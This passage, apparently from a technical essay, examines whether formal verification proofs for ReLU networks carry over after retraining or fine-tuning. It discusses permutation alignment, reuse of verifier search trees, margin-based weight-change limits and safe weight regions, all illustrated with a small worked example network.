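Ainsworth and colleagues carried out that search in three ways. Their fastest method, weight matching, looks for the permutation that brings the second network's weights as close as possible to the first's. Solving this problem exactly is NP-hard when there are more than two layers of weights, because the best order for one layer depends on the orders of its neighbours. But if the neighbours are held fixed, ordering a single layer is an assignment problem, like allocating workers to jobs, which a computer can solve quickly. The method goes through the layers in random order, solving one at a time, until nothing improves. A second method pairs neurons that respond similarly to the training data, and a third, much slower one adjusts the permutation to reduce the error at the midpoint of the line.

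All three methods removed the barrier between networks with three hidden layers of 512 neurons that classify handwritten digits. Weight matching also removed it between two ResNet classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, but only after Ainsworth and colleagues had widened the networks well beyond their ordinary width. On the larger ImageNet collection, the barrier fell by 67 per cent.

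Ainsworth and colleagues list known failures of their search for a matching permutation, which include networks that are too narrow, early in training, or trained with a badly chosen learning rate. A failed search doesn't prove that no good permutation exists, and they leave open whether the search misses one in narrow networks or those networks differ in some other way. They also constructed one pair of tiny networks by hand and checked all four permutations, none of which removed the barrier. Gradient descent may never produce such a pair, but because one exists, the architecture alone cannot guarantee a match.

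These failures matter here because formally verified networks tend to be narrow. ACAS Xu networks have twice as many layers as those in the successful digit experiment, and the layers are about a tenth as wide. Depth seems to hurt alignment too, since Entezari and colleagues found little improvement from their own permutation search as they added layers. None of these researchers tested an ACAS Xu network, so their results don't establish how well two of them would align, but the narrow layers and greater depth are unfavourable.

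In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) report that reordering neurons often leaves a barrier between separately trained transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Transformers have further symmetries, since their attention heads can also be reordered, and the vector that carries information from layer to layer (the residual stream) can be rotated if the weights that read from it and write to it are rotated to match. By using these symmetries as well, Theus and colleagues found lines with low or zero barriers between separately trained image transformers and between separately trained GPT-2 language models. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) extends weight matching to models that divide their work among many sub-networks.

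Rotation is less convenient for a proof than reordering because it computes new weights and rounds them, whereas reordering leaves their values unchanged. The stored rotated network therefore only approximates the original function. An engineer could avoid this problem by deploying the rotated weights and proving the property for those. Theus and colleagues also tried soft matches, in which one neuron corresponds to a mixture of several. These improved test performance but don't preserve the function exactly, so a proof about the matched network would not establish the same property for the trained one.

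### Average loss and every input

Even if error stayed constant along the line between the two networks, a guarantee for one would not carry over to the other, because the barrier measures average error over test examples, while a property covers every input in its region. Frankle and colleagues count a rise in error of less than two percentage points as no barrier, which allows almost 200 extra mistakes on 10,000 test images.

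The two measures can differ widely, as the small network shows. If the loss is half the squared difference from the original output, averaged over the square, then it is 0.46 halfway between the network and its swapped copy, which is a high barrier. The property still holds there with its full margin of 0.1, because the output is 0.1 everywhere.

Now leave the neurons in their original order and rescale neuron 2 by a = 2. Its incoming weights become 2 and −2 and its outgoing weight −0.5, and the function stays the same. Halfway between the original and this copy, the incoming weights are 1.5 and −1.5 and the outgoing weight is −0.75. Since 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125, the network in the middle computes

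y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 1.125 ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1

The loss is now 0.00065, about 700 times lower than in the swapped case. At (1, 0), however, y = 1 − 1.125 + 0.1 = −0.025, so the property is false. The violations fill a thin triangle covering about 1/850 of the square. The guarantee therefore fails partway along this line, even though both ends satisfy the property and compute exactly the same function, and the barrier between them is close to zero.

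Bürgin and colleagues describe a similar gap in larger networks. Data usually occupy a small part of the input space, so two networks can agree closely on the inputs that occur in practice and differ substantially elsewhere. Properties often concern those other inputs, such as rare encounters between aircraft that few training examples cover.

### Fine-tuned networks mostly keep their order

Most updates to a deployed network start from the old weights, so each neuron begins in its old position. For two neurons to swap positions, each would have to acquire the other's weights, which is a large change to make in small training steps.

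Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, measured the distances between the weights of trained image classifiers. They fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained others from random weights on the same tasks. On photographs, clip art and quick sketches, two fine-tuned networks were 178 to 219 apart, and two networks trained from scratch were 777 to 822 apart. Each fine-tuned network was 157 to 195 from its own starting point. The difference was much smaller on chest X-rays, where two fine-tuned networks were 200 apart and two trained from scratch were 255 apart. Neyshabur and colleagues found no barrier between two fine-tuned networks in the cases they plotted, but clear barriers between networks trained from scratch, even when both had started from the same random weights.

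Permutation is therefore mainly a problem for retraining from scratch. But a fine-tuned network can keep its neurons in order and still use them differently. On the X-ray task, Neyshabur and colleagues compared the fine-tuned network's features with those of the network it started from, using a score that equals 1 for identical features. The score was 0.62 in the first layer and 0.05 in the last group of layers. Moving from everyday photographs to X-rays is a larger change than most updates to a verified controller, so a routine update would probably alter the features less.

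Language models are another exception. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) reports that models fine-tuned from the same weights can fall into a few groups with barriers between them, and that the groups handle unfamiliar test data differently. When the researchers applied the alignment methods of Ainsworth and colleagues, the best match they found left every neuron in place. The barriers apparently came from differences in what the models had learned, and relabelling the neurons in a proof would not remove those differences.

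### Moving a proof between separately trained networks

The alignment researchers discussed here wanted to merge networks or understand why training works, and none of them tried to transfer a proof. The closest analogue, *Transferring Learning Trajectories of Neural Networks* (2023), describes transferring the weight changes from one training run to a network with different starting weights. The transferred changes gave better accuracy than random guessing and made later training faster. When both starting networks were pretrained, mild barriers remained after permutation. Further training can correct an imperfect transfer of this kind, but a proof with one false step is invalid until a verifier has repaired it.

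To reuse a proof, an engineer would probably start by aligning the new network with the old one, then relabel the old search tree and have the verifier compute fresh bounds for each of its cases. A poor alignment would slow verification down but could not lead to a false proof, because every neuron is either on or off, so the cases cover every input whichever neurons the tree splits on. In the swapped small network, the bound would still be −0.4, so the verifier would split on neuron 1 and finish. Splitting on a stable neuron adds little work, since one of the two cases is almost empty. If the neuron is unstable but irrelevant to the property, each case needs as much work as before the split, and ten such splits in a row could multiply the work by 1,024. At some point it would be faster to discard the old tree, and only experiments could show where that point lies.

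*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) argues that earlier experiments support only pairwise matches: for any two networks some permutation works, but there may be no single ordering of each network that suits all the others at once. Merging many networks requires such an ordering, but reusing an old proof for one new network requires only a match between that network and the original, so the existing evidence is at least of the right kind. The same researchers found that a single permutation can align two training runs at successive stages, so one matching might serve for several versions.

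One could also design the network so that each neuron takes the same role in every run. Bürgin and colleagues study architectures in which some weights keep fixed random values, different for each neuron, while training adjusts the rest. This removes the exact permutation symmetry, but it doesn't always give the neurons consistent roles. For example, if a neuron has no connection to one pixel of an image, it can often get the value from neighbouring pixels, so on real images it can still take another neuron's role. Roles are more consistent when a feature needs much larger weights in one neuron than in another, because training will then tend to put the feature in the neuron that needs smaller weights. Even then, the two runs would share neuron roles but not exact weights, so the verifier would still have to prove the property for the new network.

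## A verifier's search tree after the weights change

Fine-tuning usually keeps a network's neurons in the same order, so the neuron names in an old search tree still refer to the right neurons. The amount of work the tree saves depends on how much the weights have changed. Ugare and colleagues measured this with IVAN, a tool that verifies a network by branch and bound, stores the search tree, and starts from that tree when the weights change.

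### Replaying the tree on new weights

Each branch of a search tree has a label such as "neuron 3 on" or "neuron 3 off". The labels contain no weights, so the tree is meaningful for any network with the same architecture. As the previous section explained, the tree's end nodes, or leaves, cover every input whatever the weights are. If the new network satisfies the property in every leaf, it therefore satisfies the property on the whole input region. Ugare and colleagues prove this by induction on the number of splits, and the soundness of IVAN follows.

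The lower bounds stored at the leaves depend on the weights, so IVAN must recompute the bound for every leaf. If a new bound is below zero, IVAN continues from that leaf with ordinary branch and bound.

In the small network, a tool that copied the old bounds would have certified a false property. The tree has a root and two leaves, one with neuron 2 on and one with it off, and the original weights give a lower bound of 0.1 at both leaves. The leaves still cover the square after the training step that broke the property. With neuron 2 off, the new bound is 0.09, so that leaf closes. With neuron 2 on, the new bound is −0.0094, and the verifier finds the counterexample at (1, 0). The old tree can save the verifier from searching for good splits, but it is not evidence that the property holds for the new weights.

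In the nine-node example by Ugare and colleagues, verifying the updated network from scratch requires nine bound computations and four splits. Starting from the five old leaves requires only five bound computations and no splits, because all five leaves close with the new weights.

Replaying a tree with L leaves requires computing L + 2s bounds, where s is the number of further splits. A run from scratch that ends with F leaves requires 2F − 1. If the new network needs exactly the old tree, replaying it avoids almost half the bounds. But if the old tree has 50 leaves and every leaf needs one more split, the replay requires 150 bounds, while a fresh run with better splits that ended with 40 leaves would require 79.

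### Learned conflicts

Some verifiers also store facts they prove during the search. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that records conflicts, which are combinations of neuron states that cannot occur together with a violation of the property. If "neuron 4 on and neuron 9 off" is a conflict, a later run can skip every branch that contains both. A SAT solver, a program that checks whether a set of true-or-false conditions is consistent, can sometimes deduce the states of other neurons by combining the stored conflicts.

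Elsaleh and colleagues prove that a conflict stays valid for a second problem if the network is the same, the new input region lies inside the old one, and the new set of forbidden outputs lies inside the old set. Shrinking the region or the set cannot create a new violation, but changing the weights can. In the original small network, "neuron 2 on" is a conflict by itself, because y is at least 0.1 wherever neuron 2 is on. After the training step, neuron 2 is on at (1, 0) and the output there is negative. A verifier that kept the conflict would skip the branch containing this counterexample. It can still split on whether neuron 2 is on or off, since that split covers every case for any weights, but the conflict was proved only for the original weights.

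Ugare and colleagues note that general-purpose logic solvers have the same limitation: they reuse what they have learned when a user adds or deletes constraints, but not when the numbers inside the constraints change. Ugare and colleagues also tried a commercial optimizer's warm-start feature, which begins from an earlier solution, and found no significant speedup.

A verifier can save time by reusing conflicts while the network's weights stay fixed. Elsaleh and colleagues searched for the largest distance within which a digit classifier's answer stays the same, which means verifying the same network at many distances. Reusing conflicts cut their average time per image from 316 to 234 seconds.

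Elsaleh and colleagues also ran a test on a network that was being retrained. The network serves as a certificate that a simulated spacecraft reaches its dock while avoiding unsafe states. A verifier looks for inputs where the certificate fails, training continues with those inputs added to the data, and the cycle repeats. They collected 680 verification problems from this loop. On the 491 that needed their input region split, reusing conflicts cut the average time from 84 to 44 seconds. The verifier reused each problem's conflicts only on the smaller regions split off from that problem, so no conflict carried over from one version of the network to the next.

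### Which splits to keep

Besides replaying the old tree, IVAN scores each split by how much the lower bound rises from the parent node to the worse of its two children. In the original small network, splitting on neuron 2 raised the bound from −0.4 to 0.1 in both children, so its score is 0.5. IVAN averages each neuron's scores over the whole tree and blends the average with the verifier's usual rule for choosing the next split. Neurons that were worth splitting on in the old network therefore get priority in the new one.

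IVAN also removes splits that scored below a threshold. When it removes a split, it keeps the part of the tree below the child whose bound had changed less and discards the part below the other. The smaller tree still covers every input because each remaining split divides its region into an "on" case and an "off" case. In the nine-node example, this removes the first split, and three leaves remain. All three close on the new weights, so the proof takes three bounds instead of nine.

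If a retrained network violates the property, the verifier can stop at the first real counterexample, so the order in which it visits the leaves affects how long the search takes. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes a method that first revisits the leaf containing the old counterexample if the network already violated the property before the update. In the paper's worked example, one solver step finds a new counterexample in that leaf, with the same activation pattern as the old one.

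In *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) order all the old leaves by how likely they are to contain a counterexample. The simpler version of their tool, Olive, visits the deepest leaves first and breaks ties by lowest old bound. Bounds are tighter in deep leaves, so a counterexample found there is more likely to be real. They tested Olive on 1,445 problems from 15 altered versions of five networks, made by pruning and quantization. It was clearly faster than IVAN where a counterexample existed and about as fast where the property held. The second result is expected, because a proof has to close every leaf regardless of order.

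### Quantized weights and random noise

Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN on five image classifiers. The properties required the label to stay the same as long as no pixel changed by more than a small amount. In the main experiment they rounded the weights to 16 or 8 bits. In a stress test they changed every weight at random by 2, 5 or 10 per cent and verified 100 properties on each network. The table gives the speedup over verification from scratch, so a figure below 1 means reusing the old tree was slower.

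| Network | Neurons | 16-bit | 8-bit | 2% noise | 5% noise | 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 512 | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Digits, convolutional | 9,508 | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Photographs, convolutional | 4,852 | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| Photographs, wider | 6,244 | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| Photographs, deeper | 6,756 | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

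At 10 per cent, reusing the old tree was slower than starting afresh on four of the five networks and barely faster on the fifth. On the convolutional digit network, the speedup had already fallen to 0.57 at 5 per cent. The proofs were still sound because IVAN computed new bounds throughout.

The full set of techniques matters even when the weights are only rounded. When Ugare and colleagues replayed the old tree without removing or reordering any splits, the speedup at 8 bits ranged from 0.75x (a slowdown) to 1.27x.

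A few hard properties account for most of the gain. For the fully connected digit network at 16 bits, 86 of the 98 properties that both methods settled had old trees of five nodes or fewer, and reuse cut their total time only from 19 to 18 seconds. For the other 12, it cut the total from 160 to 23 seconds. One property took nearly half of those 160 seconds. IVAN reduced its 345-node tree to a tree with 14 leaves, which cut the time from 75.5 to 1.7 seconds. Without that property, the network's speedup would be about 2.7 instead of 4.4.

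The largest speedups were on the ACAS Xu networks, at 9.5 times with 16-bit weights and 3.1 times with 8-bit weights. For these networks, the verifier split the ranges of the five inputs instead of the states of neurons. Because the splits refer only to inputs, the tree would cover every input to any network with the same inputs, even one trained from scratch with its neurons in another order. Ugare and colleagues didn't test that case. Splitting inputs is impractical for images, which have hundreds or thousands of inputs.

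None of these experiments involved fine-tuning. Ugare and colleagues argue that changing every weight by 2 per cent already alters a network more than quantization, pruning or fine-tuning does in practice, since those often affect some layers much more than others. If they are right, reuse should work for most real updates. But the speedups with 2 per cent noise are close to those with 8-bit quantization, so the two changes seem to disrupt the search tree, at least, about equally.

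The amount that fine-tuning changes a network also varies widely. At the step size that Miahi and Belilovsky describe for reinforcement learning, a weight of 0.02 would need more than 130 steps in the same direction to move by 2 per cent. The X-ray classifiers that Neyshabur and colleagues fine-tuned ended up with late-layer features that hardly resembled the originals. IVAN's results are encouraging for the first kind of update but provide little evidence about the second.

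### How moved weights undo old splits

A neuron switches between on and off where its input is zero. In the original small network, neuron 2 switches along the diagonal of the square, where x₁ = x₂. After the training step that broke the property, this line runs from about (0, 0.01) to (0.96, 1), and neuron 2 has gone from off to on in a strip covering 2.4 per cent of the square. Neuron 1's line used to touch the square only at the corner (0, 0). It now cuts off a tiny triangle there, so neuron 1 has gone from stable to unstable.

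In later layers, a neuron's boundary moves because its own weights have changed and because the values arriving from earlier layers have changed. The size of a weight change does not determine how far the boundary moves. Multiplying a neuron's weights and bias by the same factor leaves the boundary where it was, while much smaller changes move it if they alter the weights and bias by different proportions.

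These shifts make the old tree less effective in two ways. When a stable neuron becomes unstable, the verifier has to replace its exact value with the triangle relaxation. The bounds at leaves that used to close can then fall below zero, so the verifier has to split those leaves again. Old splits can also stop helping if the neurons they split on no longer affect the output much.

This explanation fits the stress test, but Ugare and colleagues did not measure it directly by counting how many neurons had changed state. They attribute the slowdown to a mismatch between the old tree and the one the new network needs. They also show that the old tree is certain to work if changes to the last layer stay within a limit that depends on the verified margin.

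### Very wide networks

In a very wide network, training can change the output substantially while leaving the activation pattern almost constant. A calculation for one hidden layer shows why. Take m neurons and the output

y = (1/√m) × (a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₘhₘ),

where each a is fixed at +1 or −1 at random and each h is a neuron's value. Only the incoming weights are trained. They start at random, scaled so that each neuron's input for a given training example has a standard normal distribution.

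Suppose gradient descent has to raise y by 1 on that one example. About half the neurons are on, and training moves each one's input by the same distance δ, up if its a is +1 and down if its a is −1. These changes raise y by about (1/√m) × (m/2) × δ, so δ must be about 2/√m. A neuron switches off only if its a is −1 and its input began between 0 and δ, which is true of about 0.4√m neurons.

About 4 neurons switch in a network of 100 (4 per cent), about 40 in a network of 10,000 (0.4 per cent), and about 400 in a network of a million (0.04 per cent). In wide networks, the neural tangent kernel K, used earlier to predict the effect of one training step, therefore hardly changes during training, and its predictions are nearly exact.

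The property can fail even if the activation pattern stays constant. The training step raises the output by 1 in all three networks, and a step that lowered it by 1 would have broken any requirement with a smaller margin at that input. The number of neurons that switch also grows with width, although their share shrinks, and the worst-case running time of branch and bound depends on the number of unstable neurons. The calculation covers one layer and one training example, whereas real networks have more layers and learn from many examples. The changed features in the X-ray classifiers suggest that ordinary fine-tuning can differ greatly from this idealized case.

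### Bounds that cover many cases

Another way to save work is to prove one general result and show that later cases fall under it. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) studies when this saves work. Its method stores a template, which is a set of ranges for the neurons of one layer, together with a proof that any values within those ranges lead to an acceptable output. For each new query (an input region to verify on the same network), the verifier computes ranges up to that layer. If the layer's ranges all lie inside the template's, the query needs no further work.

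The template has to be wide enough to contain many queries but narrow enough that the verifier can still prove the property for it. Unstable neurons make it hard to meet both requirements. If a neuron is unstable for some query, its range includes values on both sides of zero, and so does any wider range that contains it. The neuron is therefore also unstable in any template that covers that query. Each unstable neuron adds slack, and with enough of them the verifier can no longer prove the property.

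Das and colleagues measure the problem by the share of a layer's neurons that are jointly stable, meaning stable in at least a given fraction of the queries. For example, if 60 of a layer's 200 neurons are unstable in at least one query, then 70 per cent are jointly stable across all the queries, and a template that covers every query must include 60 unstable neurons. This can happen even if each query has only five unstable neurons, as long as the five differ enough between queries.

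They then measured joint stability in 12 networks, trained on two image collections with six training methods. Every network had seven layers of 200 neurons. For each of 100 images per network, they generated 1,000 queries by letting between 1 and 30 randomly chosen pixels vary, and checked how many fell inside a single template. In the first layer, joint stability usually dropped quickly as the required fraction of queries rose, and templates covered few queries. Both improved in later layers. In the second layer of the digit networks, the template covered roughly 80 per cent of queries after one form of certified training (training that aims to make the network easier to verify) and fewer than 60 per cent after another.

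Joint stability was necessary for good coverage but not sufficient. Two of the photograph networks had many jointly stable neurons in their early layers, but templates at those layers covered few queries. A neuron can be on in every query and still have ranges that differ too much between queries for one template to contain them.

Templates in later layers cover more queries but save less work on each. If every layer takes the same amount of computation, a template after layer 2 of 7 that covers 80 per cent of queries avoids about 57 per cent of the computation, not counting the work of building and checking the template. A template after layer 6 avoids at most 14 per cent.

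In a larger test with 750,000 queries per network, Das and colleagues compared template reuse at fixed layers with verification without templates and found speedups from 0.86 to 1.91. On the photograph network with standard training, the templates covered almost no queries, so building and checking them only added time. Their own tool, FastCert, first tries 200 sample queries per image and uses templates only where they are likely to help. Its speedups ranged from 0.96 to 2.10.

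These experiments varied the queries and the training method but used each template only on the network it came from, so they do not measure how retraining affects a template. The argument about unstable neurons still applies after retraining, because it concerns only ranges. If a neuron is unstable in any version of a network, it is also unstable under ranges that cover all the versions. In the small network, neuron 1 was stable under the original weights, but it is unstable under ranges that cover both those weights and the weights after the training step at half the learning rate.

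A neuron that is always on in one case and always off in another is stable in both, but it also becomes unstable in a shared template. Das and colleagues found no such neurons among queries to a single network. They are more likely to appear when comparing networks trained from scratch, where neurons in the same position often have different roles.

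## How much weight change a verified margin tolerates

A verified margin can sometimes extend a guarantee to new weights without another run of the verifier. If the margin is 0.1 and retraining lowered the output by at most 0.05 anywhere in the region, the property still holds. This argument requires a theorem that bounds the change in the output based on the size of the weight change.

### A limit for the last layer

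Ugare and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind for changes to the last layer's weights, assuming that the biases and all earlier layers stay the same. They write the property as C·Y ≥ 0, where Y is the list of outputs, C is a list of fixed numbers, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. If the first of two scores must be at least as high as the second, C is (1, −1). The theorem uses four more quantities:

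- LB is the lower bound on C·Y that the verifier computed with its search tree. When it is positive, it is the verified margin.
- ‖C‖ is the length of C, the square root of its summed squares.
- η is the greatest length that the list of values entering the last layer can have, according to the verifier's bounds.
- ‖E‖ is the size of the weight change, the square root of the summed squared changes (the Frobenius norm).

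If ‖E‖ ≤ |LB| / (‖C‖ × η), a search tree that proved the property for the old weights also proves it for the new ones.

To prove this, let z be the values entering the last layer, W its weights and b its biases. The old output is Wz + b and the new one is Wz + Ez + b, so C·Y changes by C·(Ez). That change cannot exceed ‖C‖ × ‖E‖ × ‖z‖, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and ‖z‖ is at most η. The earlier layers are unchanged, so the verifier's bounds allow the same values of z. The lower bound therefore falls by at most ‖C‖ × ‖E‖ × η, which is no more than |LB|, so a positive bound cannot become negative. The argument also holds with a ReLU at the output, because a ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers.

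By the same calculation, a negative lower bound cannot rise above zero, so a tree that failed before will fail again unless the new bound is exactly zero. Even if the tree fails, the property may still be true, but proving it takes more splits.

In the small network, C is 1, LB is 0.1, and η is 2 because h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 0 at the input (1, 1). So the limit is 0.1/2 = 0.05. The training step at rate 0.01 moved the two output weights by −0.03 and −0.01, a change of size 0.032, within the limit. If the step had changed only those two weights, the theorem would have guaranteed an output of at least 0.037 on the whole square. The actual minimum would have been 0.06, at (1, 0).

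The other weight changes broke the property. The lower output bias reduced the output at (1, 0) by another 0.01, and the changes to the first layer reduced it by 0.059, leaving it at −0.0094. An engineer can extend the theorem to the output bias by treating it as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1. This raises η to √5 and lowers the limit to 0.045, which is still more than the 0.033 by which the step changed the output layer. The theorem still doesn't cover the first layer, because changing that layer changes the possible values of z.

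*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (Evans and Tanner, 2026) calculates the smallest change to one layer that produces a chosen output. For a single input, this is the required change in the layer's result divided by the length of the vector of values entering the layer. At (1, 0), the small network's output has to fall by 0.1 and the entering values are (1, 1), so the smallest harmful change is 0.1/√2 = 0.071, which lowers both output weights by 0.05. No other input in the square gives a smaller figure. The limit of 0.05 is somewhat cautious because it combines the lowest output, at (1, 0), with the largest entering values, at (1, 1).

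For earlier layers, the formula works only if the rest of the network is invertible near the relevant values, which a ReLU network often isn't. Evans and Tanner tested it on a five-layer network with leaky ReLUs, which shrink negative values instead of setting them to zero. The calculated minimum weight change ranged from 0.10 to 0.42 across layers. They then trained one layer at a time to change the network's answer on one input while penalizing large weight changes. Every successful change was larger than the calculated minimum, in two cases by only about 6 per cent.

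### Changes in every layer

Most retraining changes all the layers. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, give a limit for this case. They wanted to explain why networks perform well on new data, but their inequality holds for every input up to a given length, so it can also carry over a proof. For a ReLU network with d layers and no biases,

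change in output ≤ e × B × (‖W₁‖ × … × ‖W_d‖) × (r₁ + … + r_d).

Here e is about 2.718, B is the greatest length of an input, and ‖Wᵢ‖ is the spectral norm of layer i, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a vector. The relative change rᵢ is the spectral norm of the change to layer i divided by ‖Wᵢ‖. The inequality requires every rᵢ to be at most 1/d.

To see where it comes from, follow the error through the network. Layer i stretches the error it receives by at most ‖Wᵢ‖(1 + rᵢ), and its own weight change adds a new error of at most rᵢ‖Wᵢ‖ times the length of the values passing through. After the last layer, the total is at most

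B × (‖W₁‖ × … × ‖W_d‖) × [(1 + r₁) × … × (1 + r_d) − 1].

If the relative changes sum to at most 1, the bracketed expression is at most e times their sum, which gives the inequality.

Suppose a network has six layers of norm 2 and inputs of length 1, and the margin tolerates any change in the output smaller than 1. The norms multiply to 64. If every layer changes by the same fraction r, the inequality requires 2.718 × 64 × 6r to be less than 1, so r must be below about 0.1 per cent. Using the bracket directly raises the limit to 0.26 per cent. With ten layers, the limit from the inequality falls to 0.0036 per cent. With six layers of norm 1, it is 6 per cent, so reducing the norms raises the limit far more than the sharper calculation does.

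A limit of 0.1 per cent is very strict. Increasing every weight in the six-layer network by 0.4 per cent, about the smallest change that is not lost when rounding to bfloat16, would be four times the limit.

### Why the worst case is usually too pessimistic

That 0.4 per cent increase would change the output much less than the limit suggests. Since the network has no biases, the increase multiplies the output by 1.004⁶, making it 2.4 per cent longer. An output of length 5 would change by 0.12, well within the allowed 1. Only an output longer than about 41 would change by more than 1, and the inequality must hold for lengths up to 64.

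An output reaches length 64 only if the vector entering each layer points in the direction that layer stretches most, which need not happen. For example, one layer might double its first input and delete its second, while the next deletes the first and doubles the second. Both layers have norm 2, so their norms multiply to 4, but together they output zero for every input. ReLUs can also shorten the vector by setting negative entries to zero.

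Multiplying the matrices first and then taking the norm of the product avoids part of this error. Evans and Tanner did this for a ten-layer network without ReLUs, changing one layer at a time. Their limit was much closer to the smallest changes that had an effect than the layer-by-layer worst case would suggest. With ReLUs, the product depends on which neurons are on, so a proof for a whole input region would need a limit for every activation pattern that occurs there.

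Evans and Tanner also measured the gap in an image classifier, ResNet18. Under their general limit, the classifier's answer on an image can change only if the weights move by at least the image's margin divided by (√2 × L). The margin is the winning score's lead over the runner-up, and L is the greatest rate at which the scores can change per unit of weight change. For one image, the margin was 2.55 and L was about 564, so the limit was 0.0032. Pruning that moved the weights by 0.073, about 23 times the limit, left the answer unchanged, and pruning that moved them by 0.091 changed it. Evans and Tanner had trained this network to give wrong answers once pruned, so an ordinary network might tolerate more. They estimated L from the network's slopes at its current weights, so 0.0032 is not a proved limit.

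The experiments with IVAN provide a rough measure of how often properties survive small weight changes. Ugare and colleagues tested 384 properties across five image classifiers, and the verifier found 84 counterexamples with 16-bit weights and 84 with 8-bit weights. Each network had the same number of counterexamples at both precisions, and the number of properties proved differed by at most two per network. The equal counts suggest that coarser rounding changed few answers, although the same properties may not have failed each time. None of the experiments described here measures how many properties a verifier can prove before and after an ordinary fine-tuning run, which would be a better guide to routine updates.

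Some small weight changes are harmful. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) describes a search for the most damaging weight change within a given distance, adapted from an attack normally used on inputs. An ordinarily trained model proved fragile under this search, while training with extra terms that penalize sensitivity to weight changes made models more robust. As the step on (2, 1) showed, retraining can also make a harmful change, even though it doesn't search for the most damaging one.

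### Distance means little without a margin

A network whose weights and biases are all zero outputs 0 for every input, so proving that it satisfies y ≥ 0 is trivial, but its margin is zero. Although this network is useless in practice, it shows that even the smallest change to a verified network can make re-verification as hard as verification from scratch.

Any ReLU network can be rescaled so that its weights are arbitrarily close to zero without changing whether it satisfies y ≥ 0. To do this, we choose a small positive number s and multiply all the weights by s, the first layer's biases by s, the second layer's by s², and so on. Because ReLU(sz) = s ReLU(z), the values in layer k are multiplied by sᵏ, and a network with K layers outputs sᴷ times its old output. The output keeps its sign for every input, so the rescaled network satisfies the property exactly when the original does.

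A fast method for re-verifying a network after a sufficiently small change would also solve every verification problem of this form. Any network could be scaled down until it was close to the all-zero network, then treated as a small update of that network. The method's answer for the scaled-down network would also apply to the original. The NP-completeness result of Katz and colleagues makes such a method unlikely.

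With s = 0.001, the weights of the small network and its broken successor are all about 0.001 or smaller. The two networks are only 0.00005 apart, but only the first satisfies the property. Its verified margin has shrunk to 0.0000001, so the limits in the preceding sections correctly allow almost no change.

The same distance between old and new weights can also have different effects on two networks that compute the same function. Multiplying the incoming weights of both neurons in the small network by 100 and dividing their outgoing weights by 100 leaves the output and margin unchanged, but it raises η from 2 to 200 and lowers the limit on the output weights from 0.05 to 0.0005. Lowering both output weights by 0.001 then reduces the output at (1, 0) by 0.2, which breaks the property, compared with 0.002 in the original network. Neyshabur and colleagues make a similar point about sharpness,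 a measure of how strongly small weight changes affect a network's error. Rescaling can change sharpness, so it is not very informative unless combined with the sizes of the weights. Their inequality uses the relative change in each layer, so it gives the same limit for both versions.

### Safe weight regions

Engineers apply a margin-based limit after training, to check whether the weights have moved too far. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) instead compute a safe weight region before any update. This region, which they call a locally invariant domain, is a connected set of weight settings that all provably meet a requirement. Every later update must end inside the region, so they project any that would end outside, moving it to the nearest setting inside. The guarantee doesn't depend on the new data or the training algorithm, which would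 suit the change plans that some regulators approve in advance.

In the experiments, the region is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each weight. This makes projection easy, because any weight beyond its limit moves back to that limit. Proving that a box is safe requires bounds on the network's output that hold for every weight setting in the box. Interval arithmetic can compute these bounds as it does for a range of inputs, except that the weights now vary. This takes at most about four times as much computation as an ordinary evaluation of the network.

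If each of the small network's nine weights can move by up to r in either direction, the possible weights form a box. At the input (1, 0), each neuron's weight from x₁ and its bias can both move by r, so the neuron's value lies between 1 − 2r and 1 + 2r. The first neuron adds at least (1 − r)(1 − 2r) to the output, the second subtracts at most (1 + r)(1 + 2r), and the output bias is at least 0.1 − r. The lowest possible output is therefore 0.1 − 7r, which stays non-negative if r is at most 1/70, or about 0.014. No other input in the square has a lower worst case, so for any such r the property holds for all weights in the box.

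The table shows what happens if the training step on (2, 1) has to stay in this box, and compares two other updates.

| Update | Lowest y on the square | y at (2, 1), target 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| Ordinary step at rate 0.01 | −0.0094 | 1.87 |
| The same step, projected into the box | 0.017 | 1.94 |
| The setting in the box with the lowest y at (2, 1) | 0 | 1.91 |
| Only the weight from x₂ to h₁ changes, from 1 to 0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

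Projection preserves the property and about 70 per cent of the step's progress. However, training within this box can never reach the target, because no setting in the box gives an output below 1.91 at (2, 1).

The last row comes from a box of a different shape, which freezes eight weights and lets the weight from x₂ to h₁ take any value of −1 or more. The output on the square stays at or above 0.1 for all these values, and setting the weight to 0 gives exactly the target output at (2, 1). A useful region needs room in the directions the new task requires, which a large volume alone doesn't guarantee.

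### Finding a useful box

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for the largest box that meets a requirement on the network's average performance over a set of examples. Interval arithmetic gives the worst performance anywhere in the box for each example, and the average of these worst cases must stay above a threshold. The objective combines the size of the box with a penalty for falling below the threshold. The optimization alternates between adjusting the box's limits by gradient descent and updating the penalty's coefficient, which grows while the requirement fails.

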